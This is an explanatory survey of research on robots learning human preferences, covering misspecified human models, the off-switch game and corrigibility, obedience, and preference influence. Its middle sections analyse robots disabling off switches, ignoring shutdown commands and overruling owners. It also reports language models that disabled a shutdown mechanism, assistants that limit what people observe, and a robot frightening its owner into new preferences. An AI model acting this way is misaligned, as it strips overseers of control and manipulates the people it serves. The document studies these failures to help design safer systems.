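An online study tested the idea with a robot that fetches coffee, sometimes in the rain. The robot could carry an umbrella to stay dry, but might then spill the coffee. After the researchers removed invalid responses, twelve people had rated a humanoid robot and twelve others a wheeled one. Before seeing their robot move, people expected the humanoid to be more likely to spill than the wheeled robot (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale, p = 0.047), although the researchers had made it less likely to. They also cared more about the humanoid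 getting wet (3.67 against 2.83, p = 0.027).

A low rating for using the umbrella could mean that someone doesn't mind the robot getting wet, or that they wrongly expect a spill. When a method inferred both the preference and this false belief, it correctly found that people cared more about keeping the humanoid dry. A version that assumed people understood the robot found the opposite.

The groups were small and the p-value for spilling is only just below 0.05, so the result is better evidence that the mistake can happen than of how often it does. The method also had to assume how people turn preferences and beliefs into ratings, because behaviour alone can't separate the two.

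### Learning less from what the robot can't explain

A robot can't list every feature that people might care about, but it can notice when none of its features explain what someone did. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) do this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* by having the robot treat β as unknown and keep a joint belief over θ and β. They fix the length of θ so that the robot can tell β apart from the scale of the rewards.

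If some θ explains a demonstration well, the robot becomes confident in both that θ and a high β. If none does, a low β fits the demonstration best whatever θ is, as though the person had acted at random. The robot's belief about θ then hardly changes, because random behaviour is equally likely under every θ.

Updating this joint belief is too slow while someone is pushing the arm. Bobu and colleagues therefore compare the push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount:

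$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^{*} \rVert^2)}$$

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is how much the person minds effort. Suppose k = 2, λ = 1, and the robot's only feature is height above the table. A push of 1 unit down and 0.2 sideways gives β̂ = 25, because nearly all the effort went into changing the height. A push of 1 unit down and 5 sideways gives β̂ = 0.04, so the person was probably trying to do something the robot has no feature for.

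The robot then updates its weights by

$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta + \alpha\,p\,\big[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big]$$

where p is the probability that its features explain the push, estimated from β̂. With p = 1 this is the update that Bajcsy and colleagues used for learning from pushes, and with p = 0 the robot learns nothing. To relate β̂ to p, Bobu and colleagues used recorded pushes from twelve people whom they had told which feature to correct.

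Twelve other people then corrected a seven-jointed robot arm carrying a cup. In two tasks the robot had a feature for what they were correcting, and in the other two it didn't. Each person used both the new method and one with a fixed β. When the feature was missing, the new method had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001) and its weights moved around less (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the right feature, the two methods did not differ significantly in regret (p = 0.9991). As in the earlier study of pushes, the regret analysis seems to treat repeated attempts by the same people as independent, so the evidence is weaker than these p-values suggest.

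In the survey, people reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they didn't think the robot understood them or did the task any better. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push about a feature it doesn't know avoids learning something wrong but still doesn't learn what the person wanted. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working closely with someone could stop and ask what they meant.

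A more serious limit is that a wrong explanation can fit the person's behavior well. In another experiment, people guided the arm to keep a cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. From one starting position, some of their paths also stayed clear of a laptop, and from just one of these paths the robot could infer that the person cared about avoiding the laptop. The person who does boring tasks for 99 days would cause the same problem, because the wrong model predicts nearly everything they do and β stays high.

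Steinhardt and Evans show that evidence against a wrong model of a person can arrive late. They simulated Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. After six days, a learner that assumed noisy rationality, with an unknown amount of noise, was very confident that Alice didn't care about the task. It attributed all her behavior to noise only when she finished the task, and its estimate of how much she cared then returned to roughly where it had started. A learner that allowed for people putting too much weight on the present never became confident that she didn't care.

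To catch errors that fit well, a robot needs outside knowledge about which mistakes people tend to make. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses a language model to judge how likely each choice is to reflect a known bias, then sets β for that choice accordingly. The method made language models less likely to prefer biased responses, even when most of the training labels were biased. But the researchers simulated those labels, so the tests don't show how well the method would spot bias in real people's answers.

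### How accurate is accurate enough?

Recent studies with people have mostly tested parts of the system other than the model of the person. Merker et al. and Tung et al. tested ways of asking better questions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) varied how a real robot arm asked people for demonstrations, but used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in every condition. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), a study with 101 online participants, measured how much reward a robot would lose by acting on what it had learned, averaged over its whole belief. This is a good measure for this question, but it requires knowing the true reward.

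Even when researchers assign people a reward, it can still be hard to tell their mistakes from their preferences. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared short clips of robot behaviour, with each clip's score under the researchers' reward displayed above it. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower score, because a movement that scores well can still look clumsy. Their choices alone can't show whether they made mistakes or the researchers' reward was wrong because it didn't capture a preference for graceful movement.

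A better test would keep the people and the data the same and change only the human model. Researchers could record people using a robot at home, fit several models of increasing accuracy, and have the robot plan with what it learned from each. The same people would then choose between the resulting behaviours in new rooms, without knowing which model produced each. If they usually preferred the behaviour from the model that predicted them better, that would support Hong and colleagues' optimism. If some models predicted people almost perfectly but still produced behaviour they disliked, Steinhardt's warning would apply to real robots as well as invented examples.

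The accuracy needed also depends on what the robot has to decide. After seeing one detour, the mug robot takes the detour itself as long as it assumes a β above about 0.3. If the owner's real β is 1, the robot could underestimate it by a factor of three and still choose the same route. A robot that had to decide how many centimetres to leave between the mug and the laptop would need a much more accurate estimate of β.

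## Does uncertainty keep a robot open to correction?

Every robot's model of its owner is wrong in some way, so the owner needs to be able to stop it. But a robot that maximizes reward may have a reason to prevent this. A robot can't deliver coffee once it is off, for example, so disabling its off switch can help with almost any task, even if nobody designed it to protect itself.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about a person's preferences gives a robot a reason not to disable its off switch.

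### The off-switch game

The robot is considering one action, worth U to the person. The person knows U, and the robot has only a belief about it. The robot has three options:

- Act immediately, giving the person no chance to intervene. This is worth U.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

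A rational person allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average can't be less than the average of either:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the robot whenever the action would be harmful. This is an example of the earlier result that free information never lowers the expected value. Here, the robot gets that information from the person's decision whether to switch it off.

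The result holds only if the person's decision depends on U. If lightning stopped the robot half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act first. The same is true if the robot treats its owner as a random part of the environment.

### People who press the switch by mistake

If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10e = 6 - 10e$$

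For this to be better than acting, e must be below 0.4. More generally, if the possible gain and loss are equal and the action is good with probability p, a robot that would otherwise act should wait only if e < 1 − p, meaning the person is less likely to make a mistake than the robot. A robot that is 99 percent sure the action is good should wait only for someone who is wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

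Sometimes we don't want a robot to be open to correction. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

When acting has a negative expected value, the robot's alternative to waiting is to switch itself off. If the bad outcome were −100 instead of −10, acting would be worth −34 and waiting would be worth 6 − 46e, where e is the person's error rate. The robot would wait for anyone with an error rate below about 13 percent, and otherwise switch itself off.

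For a Gaussian belief with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the person overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and the person's decision responds more strongly to U. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the person overruled it at random.

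Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the assumptions about the shape of the belief and the pattern of mistakes. Five numbers are enough: the probability p that the action is good, the average gain G if it is good, the average loss L if it is bad, and the person's chances r₊ and r₋ of deciding correctly in each case. Waiting beats acting when

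$$(1-p)\,r_{-}\,L \;>\; p\,(1-r_{+})\,G$$

The left side is the harm the person would prevent, and the right side is the benefit they would wrongly block. In the example with gains and losses of 10, acting is worth 2. Waiting for someone who allows every good action but catches only one bad action in five is worth 2.8, so waiting is better. Waiting for someone who catches every bad action but blocks 70 percent of the good ones is worth only 1.8, so acting is better.

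A designer could try to keep the robot deferential by making it less certain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from, because it proposes the wrong ones.

Interruptions also take the person's time. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines three assumptions behind the original result: that the game happens once, that the person is rational, and that feedback carries no penalty. Small changes to these assumptions can produce a robot that resists correction. For example, if the robot is 99 percent sure, even a perfect overseer improves the expected reward by only 0.1, so a robot that counts each interruption as a loss of 0.2 will act without waiting.

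### Fully updated deference

If the robot defers because it is uncertain, it has less reason to defer as it learns. Once it has learned everything it can about the person's preferences, the person's objections give it no new information. Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

The problem can arise earlier if the robot plans ahead. Suppose it can disable its switch, watch its owner to learn whether the action is good, and then decide whether to act. If watching is free and reliable, this plan is worth 6, while waiting for an owner who errs 10 percent of the time is worth 5. The robot should therefore disable the switch now, while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information.

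Defenders of the approach reply that the owner benefits too, since the 6 and the 5 measure the owner's reward. If the robot's prior includes the owner's true preference and its model of the owner is accurate, a robot that has become confident will usually be right to overrule a mistake. The reply is good under those conditions, but people want an off switch mainly for cases where they fail.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. It has a reason to ask which colour people like, but no reason to ask whether they want paperclips. A mug robot could make the same mistake if it were unsure about the route but certain that its owner wanted the coffee. It would treat the owner's attempts to stop it as evidence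 about the route, or as noise.

A richer prior would help because it could include the possibility that people don't want the paperclips or the coffee at all. But no designer can list everything people might care about.

### A programming error that uncertainty doesn't fix

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the robot is uncertain about θ but still ignores the person. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is also a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead.

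A robot with this error values the risky action at 2 or 54, both better than 1. It takes the risky action no matter what the person orders, because no information about θ could change its decision. In 5 percent of cases, the robot has the error and θ is 1, which lowers the expected reward by 2.5. The other cases can contribute at most 1.45, so the person would do better not to use the robot. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it.

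The earlier theorems don't apply here because they assume the robot has the right beliefs about the person's reward. Carey shows that the person can do better if a separate piece of code forces the robot to obey the shutdown command. The person first orders the safe action, then orders the robot to stop if it heads for the risky one anyway. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

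But the faulty robot may be able to avoid the situations in which the command works. Giving it a large reward for shutting down creates another problem, because a working robot will then shut down too. A more careful version gives it exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. This makes the robot indifferent at the moment of shutdown, but even a tiny benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts, can be enough to make it avoid the switch.

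Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify, and a robot that has no incentive to remove it and a slight incentive to keep it. Checking a short piece of code is much easier than checking a prior over everything a person might value. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

*Human Control* (2023) gives a more positive result, proving that a robot playing an assistance game will respect shutdown requests if four conditions hold. Two of these are that the person never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the robot knows what the person has observed. These conditions would be hard to guarantee in a home.

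### Should the robot do what it is told?

Pressing an off switch is one way to give a robot an order. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a person who orders a specific action at every step and a robot that decides whether to follow each order. They proved that if the robot has the right model, infers θ from all the orders so far and maximizes expected reward, it never does worse on average than a robot that obeys every order. The two robots behave identically only if the person is rational.

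Suppose the mug robot's owner, whose orders follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1, orders the detour three times and then the short route. The robot's belief in "cautious" starts at 0.25, rises to about 0.92 after three orders, and falls to 0.66 after the fourth. This is still well above one third, so the robot takes the detour against its owner's instructions. Disobeying helps if the owner misspoke, but not if the owner has noticed that the detour is blocked.

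This kind of disobedience becomes riskier if the robot's model omits a feature that matters to the owner. Suppose the owner wants the mug at medium height and the robot's only feature is height. A positive weight makes the highest path best and a negative weight the lowest, but no weight makes the middle path the unique best choice. The robot can therefore ignore the owner's order however often it is repeated.

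Milli and colleagues simulated robots with ten actions to choose from and people who cared about ten features. Robots whose models left out some of those features were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than robots that obeyed every order. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features were more obedient, because more features make it easier to find some θ that explains an order, and they still did better than robots that always obeyed. Designers should therefore err towards including too many features, even though the extra weights make learning slower.

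How the robot estimates θ also matters. A robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate follows a person's first order whenever some θ would make that order best, provided its estimate can be large enough. A wrong β also doesn't change its choices. The robot that is optimal under a correct model has neither guarantee, so a simpler estimate can be safer when the model is wrong.

Milli and colleagues used the first of these properties to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often it would have chosen the same action using its model and that order alone. If its choices often differ from the orders, it keeps obeying. In simulation, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. The previous section's approach of treating unexplained pushes as having a low β follows a similar idea.

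Carey points out that this test can miss errors in how the robot classifies actions. Suppose the person repeatedly orders a good action that the robot can't distinguish from a bad one. The robot will predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then perform the bad action.

### Preferences that can't be put on one scale

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for safe shutdown. In their version of the game, the person first sends the robot a set of choices, and the robot uses them to learn the person's reward function before deciding whether to defer. They prove that if the person makes mistakes, a robot that keeps only a single estimate of that function never prefers to defer.

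They tested this with 1,000 simulated reward functions and 30 noisy choices for each. Robots with a single estimate never deferred, while those that kept even an approximate belief sometimes did. This is a good argument against the first view for decisions about oversight, though each simulated robot faced only one decision. The model also assumes that the person and the robot share a known prior. An earlier version, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), acknowledges that this is unlikely in reality and that people and robots may interact more than once.

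Their second requirement concerns *incomplete preferences*, which leave some pairs of options unranked. Suppose one route is safer for the laptop but the other is quieter, and the owner can't say whether safety or quiet matters more. If the robot insists on an answer, the owner may choose differently each time. A robot that assumes a single reward function will conclude that the owner is unreliable, and may then overrule them. In the earlier example, it will act without waiting if it puts the owner's error rate at 45 percent.

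Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say they can't compare two options, and having the robot learn several reward functions for each person. They proved that waiting for a rational person is then never *dominated*, meaning that no other action is better by all of that person's standards. This guarantee is weaker than the original, because several actions can be undominated and the robot may have no rule for choosing between them.

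The third requirement is that obeying a shutdown command takes priority over any amount of useful work. Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 100 for obeying and 10 for each task it completes. With eleven tasks left, it earns more by ignoring the command. An infinite bonus would prevent this, but infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 20, so the robot could no longer tell which tasks were worth doing.

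The solution is to score each action with two numbers, the first for obeying the shutdown instruction and the second for the task. The robot compares the second numbers only if the first are equal, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only if their first letters match. An action scored (1, 0) therefore beats one scored (0, 1,000,000). Such preferences are *non-Archimedean*, because no number of small gains on the task adds up to a gain in obedience.

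The first score depends on the current instruction. The robot gets a 1 if it stops when told to stop or continues when told to continue, so it has no reason to press its own switch.

A strict priority can have strange effects under uncertainty, though. If the robot averages each score separately, it will give up any amount of useful work for the slightest increase in its chance of obeying a shutdown command. It might stay beside its owner all day to avoid missing one. Benavoli and colleagues discuss a similar problem with a top-priority rule against killing, which could stop a robot from driving because every journey carries some risk. They consider shutdown easier to handle because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences. For a robot arm holding a full mug over a laptop, engineers would need to design a safe way to stop.

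Their model also takes the shutdown instruction as given, so it doesn't address a robot that prevents its owner from giving one. They leave planning over time, and how to build the two-level system, to future work.

### When the person can't see everything

In the original game, the person knows exactly what the proposed action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the person and the robot each see only part of the situation. Suppose a robot is moving a smoking pan away from a curtain, but its owner sees only that the pan is near the curtain. Even a perfectly rational owner might stop the robot while the pan is still there. Benavoli and colleagues accept that differences between what the person and the robot believe undermine both the original guarantee and their own.

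The robot may also affect what the person sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, proved that an assistant can have reasons to limit the person's information even when it has exactly the same goals. They identify three:

- Limiting one piece of information can communicate something else that only the assistant knows.
- A person's choices may reveal more about their preferences when they know less about the options, as in the earlier quarantine example.
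- A person who makes Boltzmann errors may make more mistakes when given the full information.

For the first reason, there is always a best pair of policies for the person and the assistant in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere, but it may require conventions that people wouldn't naturally use. The second reason disappears if the person acts optimally or can tell the assistant what they want. The third comes from the person's errors, so it doesn't arise with someone who acts optimally.

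Emmons and colleagues call this "interference" rather than "deception" because someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. But a robot's owner usually won't know its policy. A working off switch therefore gives less protection than it seems to, because the robot can influence whether the owner sees a reason to press it.

### What a robot test would need to measure

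These results come from proofs, invented examples and simulations, not from tests on physical robots. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and others in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Those experiments show that the problem can occur in real software, but they don't test the proposed solution, because they didn't compare systems that were uncertain about a person's preferences with systems that weren't.

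An emergency stop wired directly to a robot's motors would prevent the robot's software from deciding whether to obey, as in Carey's example. But the robot could still move out of reach or start a task before its owner could object. A useful experiment would therefore record whether a robot gives people time to intervene, and whether this changes as it becomes more confident. Some participants should care about a feature the robot doesn't know about, since they would most need to stop it.

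Researchers could also count how often people stop a helpful action or allow a harmful one. They could then put those two error rates, along with estimates of the gains and losses, into Wängberg and colleagues' inequality to calculate when a robot with accurate beliefs should wait for real people to decide.

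## Is there one stable preference to infer?

Most of the calculations so far gave each person a single θ that never changed. But people change their minds, sometimes because of what the robot does, and the data may come from several people with different preferences. Some critics also doubt that any list of numbers can describe what a person values.

### Following a preference that moves

The simplest reply to the first problem is to put the change into the model. Before each new observation, the robot allows for the chance that its owner has switched from one θ to another since the last one:

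$$b^{-}(\theta') = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta' \mid \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

It then applies Bayes' rule to b⁻ as usual.

Suppose the mug robot has seen ten detours in a row, with β = 1. If it assumes that θ never changes, its odds for "cautious" are about 47,000 to 1. If the owner then stops worrying about the laptop and takes the short route every time, the robot must see seven short carries before its belief in "cautious" drops below one third and it changes route.

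Now suppose it allows a 10 percent chance of a switch before each carry. After ten detours, its belief in "cautious" has levelled off at about 0.95. The next update starts from

$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86$$

One short carry lowers this to 0.51 and a second lowers it to 0.14, so the robot changes route after two carries instead of seven.

Allowing for changes of mind makes the robot less certain. Its belief in "cautious" never rises above 0.95, however many detours it sees, and falls back to 0.55 if it doesn't see the next ten carries. The robot also mistakes slips for changes of mind more easily. A cautious owner will take the short route by mistake on both carries in about 1.4 percent of pairs, and after two such mistakes the robot starts carrying coffee over the laptop. Someone has to choose the switching probability, and a lower one would make the robot steadier but slower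 to notice real changes.

This kind of tracking works less well when someone changes goal halfway through a job, because some of what they have already done still matters. For example, chopped vegetables can go into a salad or a stew. The robot in *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps several subsets of the person's past actions, each of which might still be relevant. When no subset fits any recipe it knows, the robot infers that the person has switched goals. It then looks for a recipe that explains the latest action and as many earlier ones as possible, dropping the most specialized actions first.

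In one study, simulated people started one of 30 recipes and switched to another, which gives 870 pairs. The robot's new method identified the second recipe sooner than an older tracker based on switching probabilities, even when the simulated people made mistakes on 10 percent of their steps. In one physical trial, a researcher gave up on a smoothie and put the yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The new method soon detected the change, while the older tracker had difficulty detecting it until the final step.

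Ghose and colleagues had to give the robot a complete list of recipes. A change of recipe is also unusually easy to spot, whereas an owner who gradually stops worrying about the laptop may never do anything that looks inconsistent.

### When asking shapes the answer

Both methods assume that the preference exists before the robot measures it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. They cite the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who offered people two bets in their best-known experiments. Many people chose the bet with a good chance of a small prize, but put a higher price on the one with a small chance of a large prize. A robot that learned from these people's choices would infer the opposite preference from one that learned from their prices. Random error doesn't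 explain these reversals well, because most of them go in the same direction.

A robot that asks about preferences could easily influence the answers. An owner who has never thought about how high a robot should carry a mug has to think about it once the robot shows two clips that differ in height. The owner's answer may depend on which clips the robot chose and which feature it mentioned.

The best reply is that a constructed preference can still be worth learning if it lasts. Someone who decides over breakfast that the mug should stay low may well want it low at lunch too. The robot can test this by asking again later in a different form, and stay uncertain if the answers disagree. It is hard to tell from the robot studies described earlier how often they would disagree, because participants in most of those studies were told which preference to express.

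### Whose preference counts

The problem is harder if the robot can change what its owner wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by adding the person's θ to the transition rule, which becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). The robot's action can then change θ as well as the physical state. Here θ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates an outcome, including beliefs and emotions.

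In the original mug table, a cautious owner gets 2 per carry when the robot takes the detour, and a hurried owner gets 1 when it takes the short route. Suppose the robot works for a hurried owner for three carries. It could take the short route each time, or it could stage a near miss over the laptop on the first carry and then take the detour twice. The near miss is worth 0 to either type of owner, but it frightens this one into becoming cautious. Which plan is better depends on which θ the robot uses to score them.

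| Preference used for scoring | Leave the owner alone | Stage a near miss |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's at each moment | 3 | 4 |
| The owner's at the end | 3 | 4 |
| The owner's at the start | 3 | 0 |

Under the first two rules, the robot should frighten its owner. This incentive comes partly from the scale of the values in the table. If both kinds of owner got 1 from the right route, the robot would gain nothing by frightening its owner.

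Scoring by the original θ removes the incentive here, but it can hold people to preferences they no longer have. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow. Scoring by the original θ can also give an assistant a reason to change someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet and then keep him from quitting.

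Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules, and every one either encouraged undesirable influence in some example or was too cautious to be practical. One rule uses the preferences the person would have had if the AI had done nothing. This seems especially difficult for a household robot, since someone without a robot may have no preferences about how robots carry mugs. Another rule allows a plan only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every θ the person might come to have, and often the only such plan is to do nothing.

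Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably help either. It would stop the mug robot from staging a near miss, which has no benefit until the third carry. But a recommender system that plans only one step ahead may choose clickbait, because users lose trust only later.

Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. I think this argument is stronger for a mug robot than for a chatbot, since a robot arm has far fewer ways to change what someone wants. But it leaves open which rule a designer should program.

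### Revealing a goal and changing one

A robot can influence a person's behaviour in ways that only reveal an existing preference. When the mug robot edged towards the laptop to see whether its owner would object, it was trying to learn θ without changing it. But moving a little closer would produce the near miss, which can frighten the owner and change θ. A robot that assumes θ is fixed will mistake a newly frightened owner for one who was cautious all along.

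*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that gets people to reveal their goals by steering them to *critical decision points*, which are states where people with different goals would do different things next. In a shared kitchen, the robot does the jobs that many recipes have in common, such as fetching a spoon or collecting water, and leaves the more specific steps to the person. Once all the ingredients for both a salad and a stew are out, for example, the person has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan.

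The robot took turns with simulated people on 30 recipes, averaging 18.7 steps each. They needed 0.70 extra steps on average, compared with 7.02 when the robot maximized information gain, 9.46 when it ignored the history of actions, and 11.0 when it updated its belief without steering the person. In a hide-and-seek game, a robot seeker also caught its opponent sooner when it steered the opponent towards critical decision points.

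A researcher played the human in the physical trials of both tasks. The simulated people never changed goals or made mistakes, so the study can't show whether steering affects what people want. Someone undecided between salad and stew might choose salad because the robot has already put out a bowl.

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving car that deliberately changes what a human driver expects of it. The car repeatedly merges in front of the same driver. If it is predictably polite, drivers learn that they can refuse to let it in. BAIT therefore estimates how much the driver expects the car to give way, and plans movements that will shift this expectation. One version tries to be predictable, while another keeps the driver unsure. An adaptive version starts keeping the driver unsure when fewer than three of the car's last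 five merges have succeeded, or when the driver seems to expect the car to yield.

Thirty people drove a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, and each faced 20 merges against each version.

| Version | Median trust (1–7) | Median comfort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 5 | 5 |
| Adaptive | 3 | 4 |
| Keeps the driver unsure | 2 | 2 |

Drivers gave way more to the adaptive version than to the predictable one (p < 0.01), and trusted it more than the version that kept them unsure (p = 0.0128). But its median trust rating of 3 was below the middle of the scale, so the adaptive car only reduced the loss of trust. Mun and colleagues also couldn't observe what drivers believed. They checked BAIT's estimates against labels they had computed using many of the same assumptions, so the close match is weak evidence that the estimates were right.

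These drivers presumably still wanted to get ahead, but they behaved differently because their belief about the car had changed. A robot that ignored this and inferred preferences from the merges would conclude that the drivers didn't mind letting it in. To avoid such mistakes, the robot has to include its own influence in its model of the human, or learn from choices it had little power to affect.

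### One preference fitted to many people

Suppose a robot works in an office where 40 percent of people are cautious and 60 percent are hurried. It asks everyone which route they prefer and stores the answers without names. If everyone answers reliably, 60 percent of the answers favour the short route, so a single θ fitted to them ranks the short route first. But with the rewards in the original table, the detour has the higher average reward, 0.8 compared with 0.6.

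*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the learned reward. It can be who is answering or something about the situation. One owner who takes the detour with full mugs and the short route with empty ones will look inconsistent to a robot that doesn't record whether the mug is full.

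Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. This helps the majority slightly but harms poorer students a lot.

They proved that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the standard method ranks options by their *Borda count*, a quantity from voting theory:

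$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{b \in A} P(a \succ b)$$

This is the average probability that option a beats another option from the set A. It depends on how often the option wins, not on how much each win matters.

The result can be very different from the average reward. *Preference Learning in Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example with options between 0 and 1, which could represent the speed at which a robot hands over a tool. Everyone values speeds up to 0.8 at their own number. Above 0.8, half the people value a speed at twice its number and the other half value it at zero, so the average value is still highest at full speed. But full speed beats a randomly chosen alternative only 55 percent of the time. A speed of 0.79 wins 89 percent of the time and half speed wins 60 percent, so both rank above full speed.

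A better algorithm can't fix this in general. If the cautious people in the office valued the detour at 1 instead of 2, they would give the same answers, but the short route would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from comparisons with hidden context. The standard method gets the ranking right if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. The office example doesn't meet this condition, because the hidden context changes which route is better.

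Their remedy is to learn a distribution of rewards for each option. In one version, every option has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the model predicts

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ suggests that something unrecorded affects how people value that option. Unlike ordinary uncertainty about θ, this spread doesn't disappear with more data.

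They tested the idea on comparisons of chatbot answers, some judged by people for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The recorded inputs explained 0.89 of the variation in the helpfulness data and 0.77 in the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were mixed without labels, a drop that showed information was missing. When another version of the method scored each answer by the low end of its distribution, it rated a harmful answer above a safe one on 13 percent of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, compared with 25 percent for the standard method. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by only two percentage points.

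The distribution is mainly useful to a robot as a warning that people disagree about the short route. The robot can't tell from it which kind of person is waiting for the coffee. The office robot also couldn't learn the spread from its one question, because a 60–40 split fits a small difference with a small σ just as well as a large difference with a large σ. It would do better to record who gave each answer and keep a separate belief for each person. Where that isn't possible, it can group people into a few types, as Nikolaidis and colleagues did for the workers refinishing a box.

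### What the numbers leave out

Even a separate, up-to-date θ for each person leaves out the reasons for their preferences. Suppose an owner takes the detour because the laptop belongs to a friend. A robot that learns a high weight on clearance will keep taking the detour after the owner has replaced the friend's laptop with an old one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a model that omits people's reasons is unlikely to extend their preferences to new situations in ways they would endorse. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that preferences mix values with other signals and don't record why someone holds them.

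Rewards that depend only on the present state and action can also miss relevant past events. If the owner has promised a colleague to keep drinks off a shared table, whether putting a mug there is acceptable depends on that promise, which the robot's state may not include. A single total also assumes that people can always trade one value against another, and the incomplete preferences discussed earlier give reason to doubt this.

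Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other where possible, and then chooses. A robot with such a model could learn that its owner cares about both safety and quiet without assuming a fixed trade-off between them. But the robot would have much more to infer, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone might not provide enough information. They propose using language models to supply some of the meaning of words such as "helpful".

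John Wentworth raises a different difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about things in their own model of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, and they infer most of these rather than observing them directly. They also care about how these things really are, not just how they appear. To help someone, an AI has to work out what in its own model corresponds to the things that person cares about, and sometimes nothing does. If someone values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what satisfying that value would mean.

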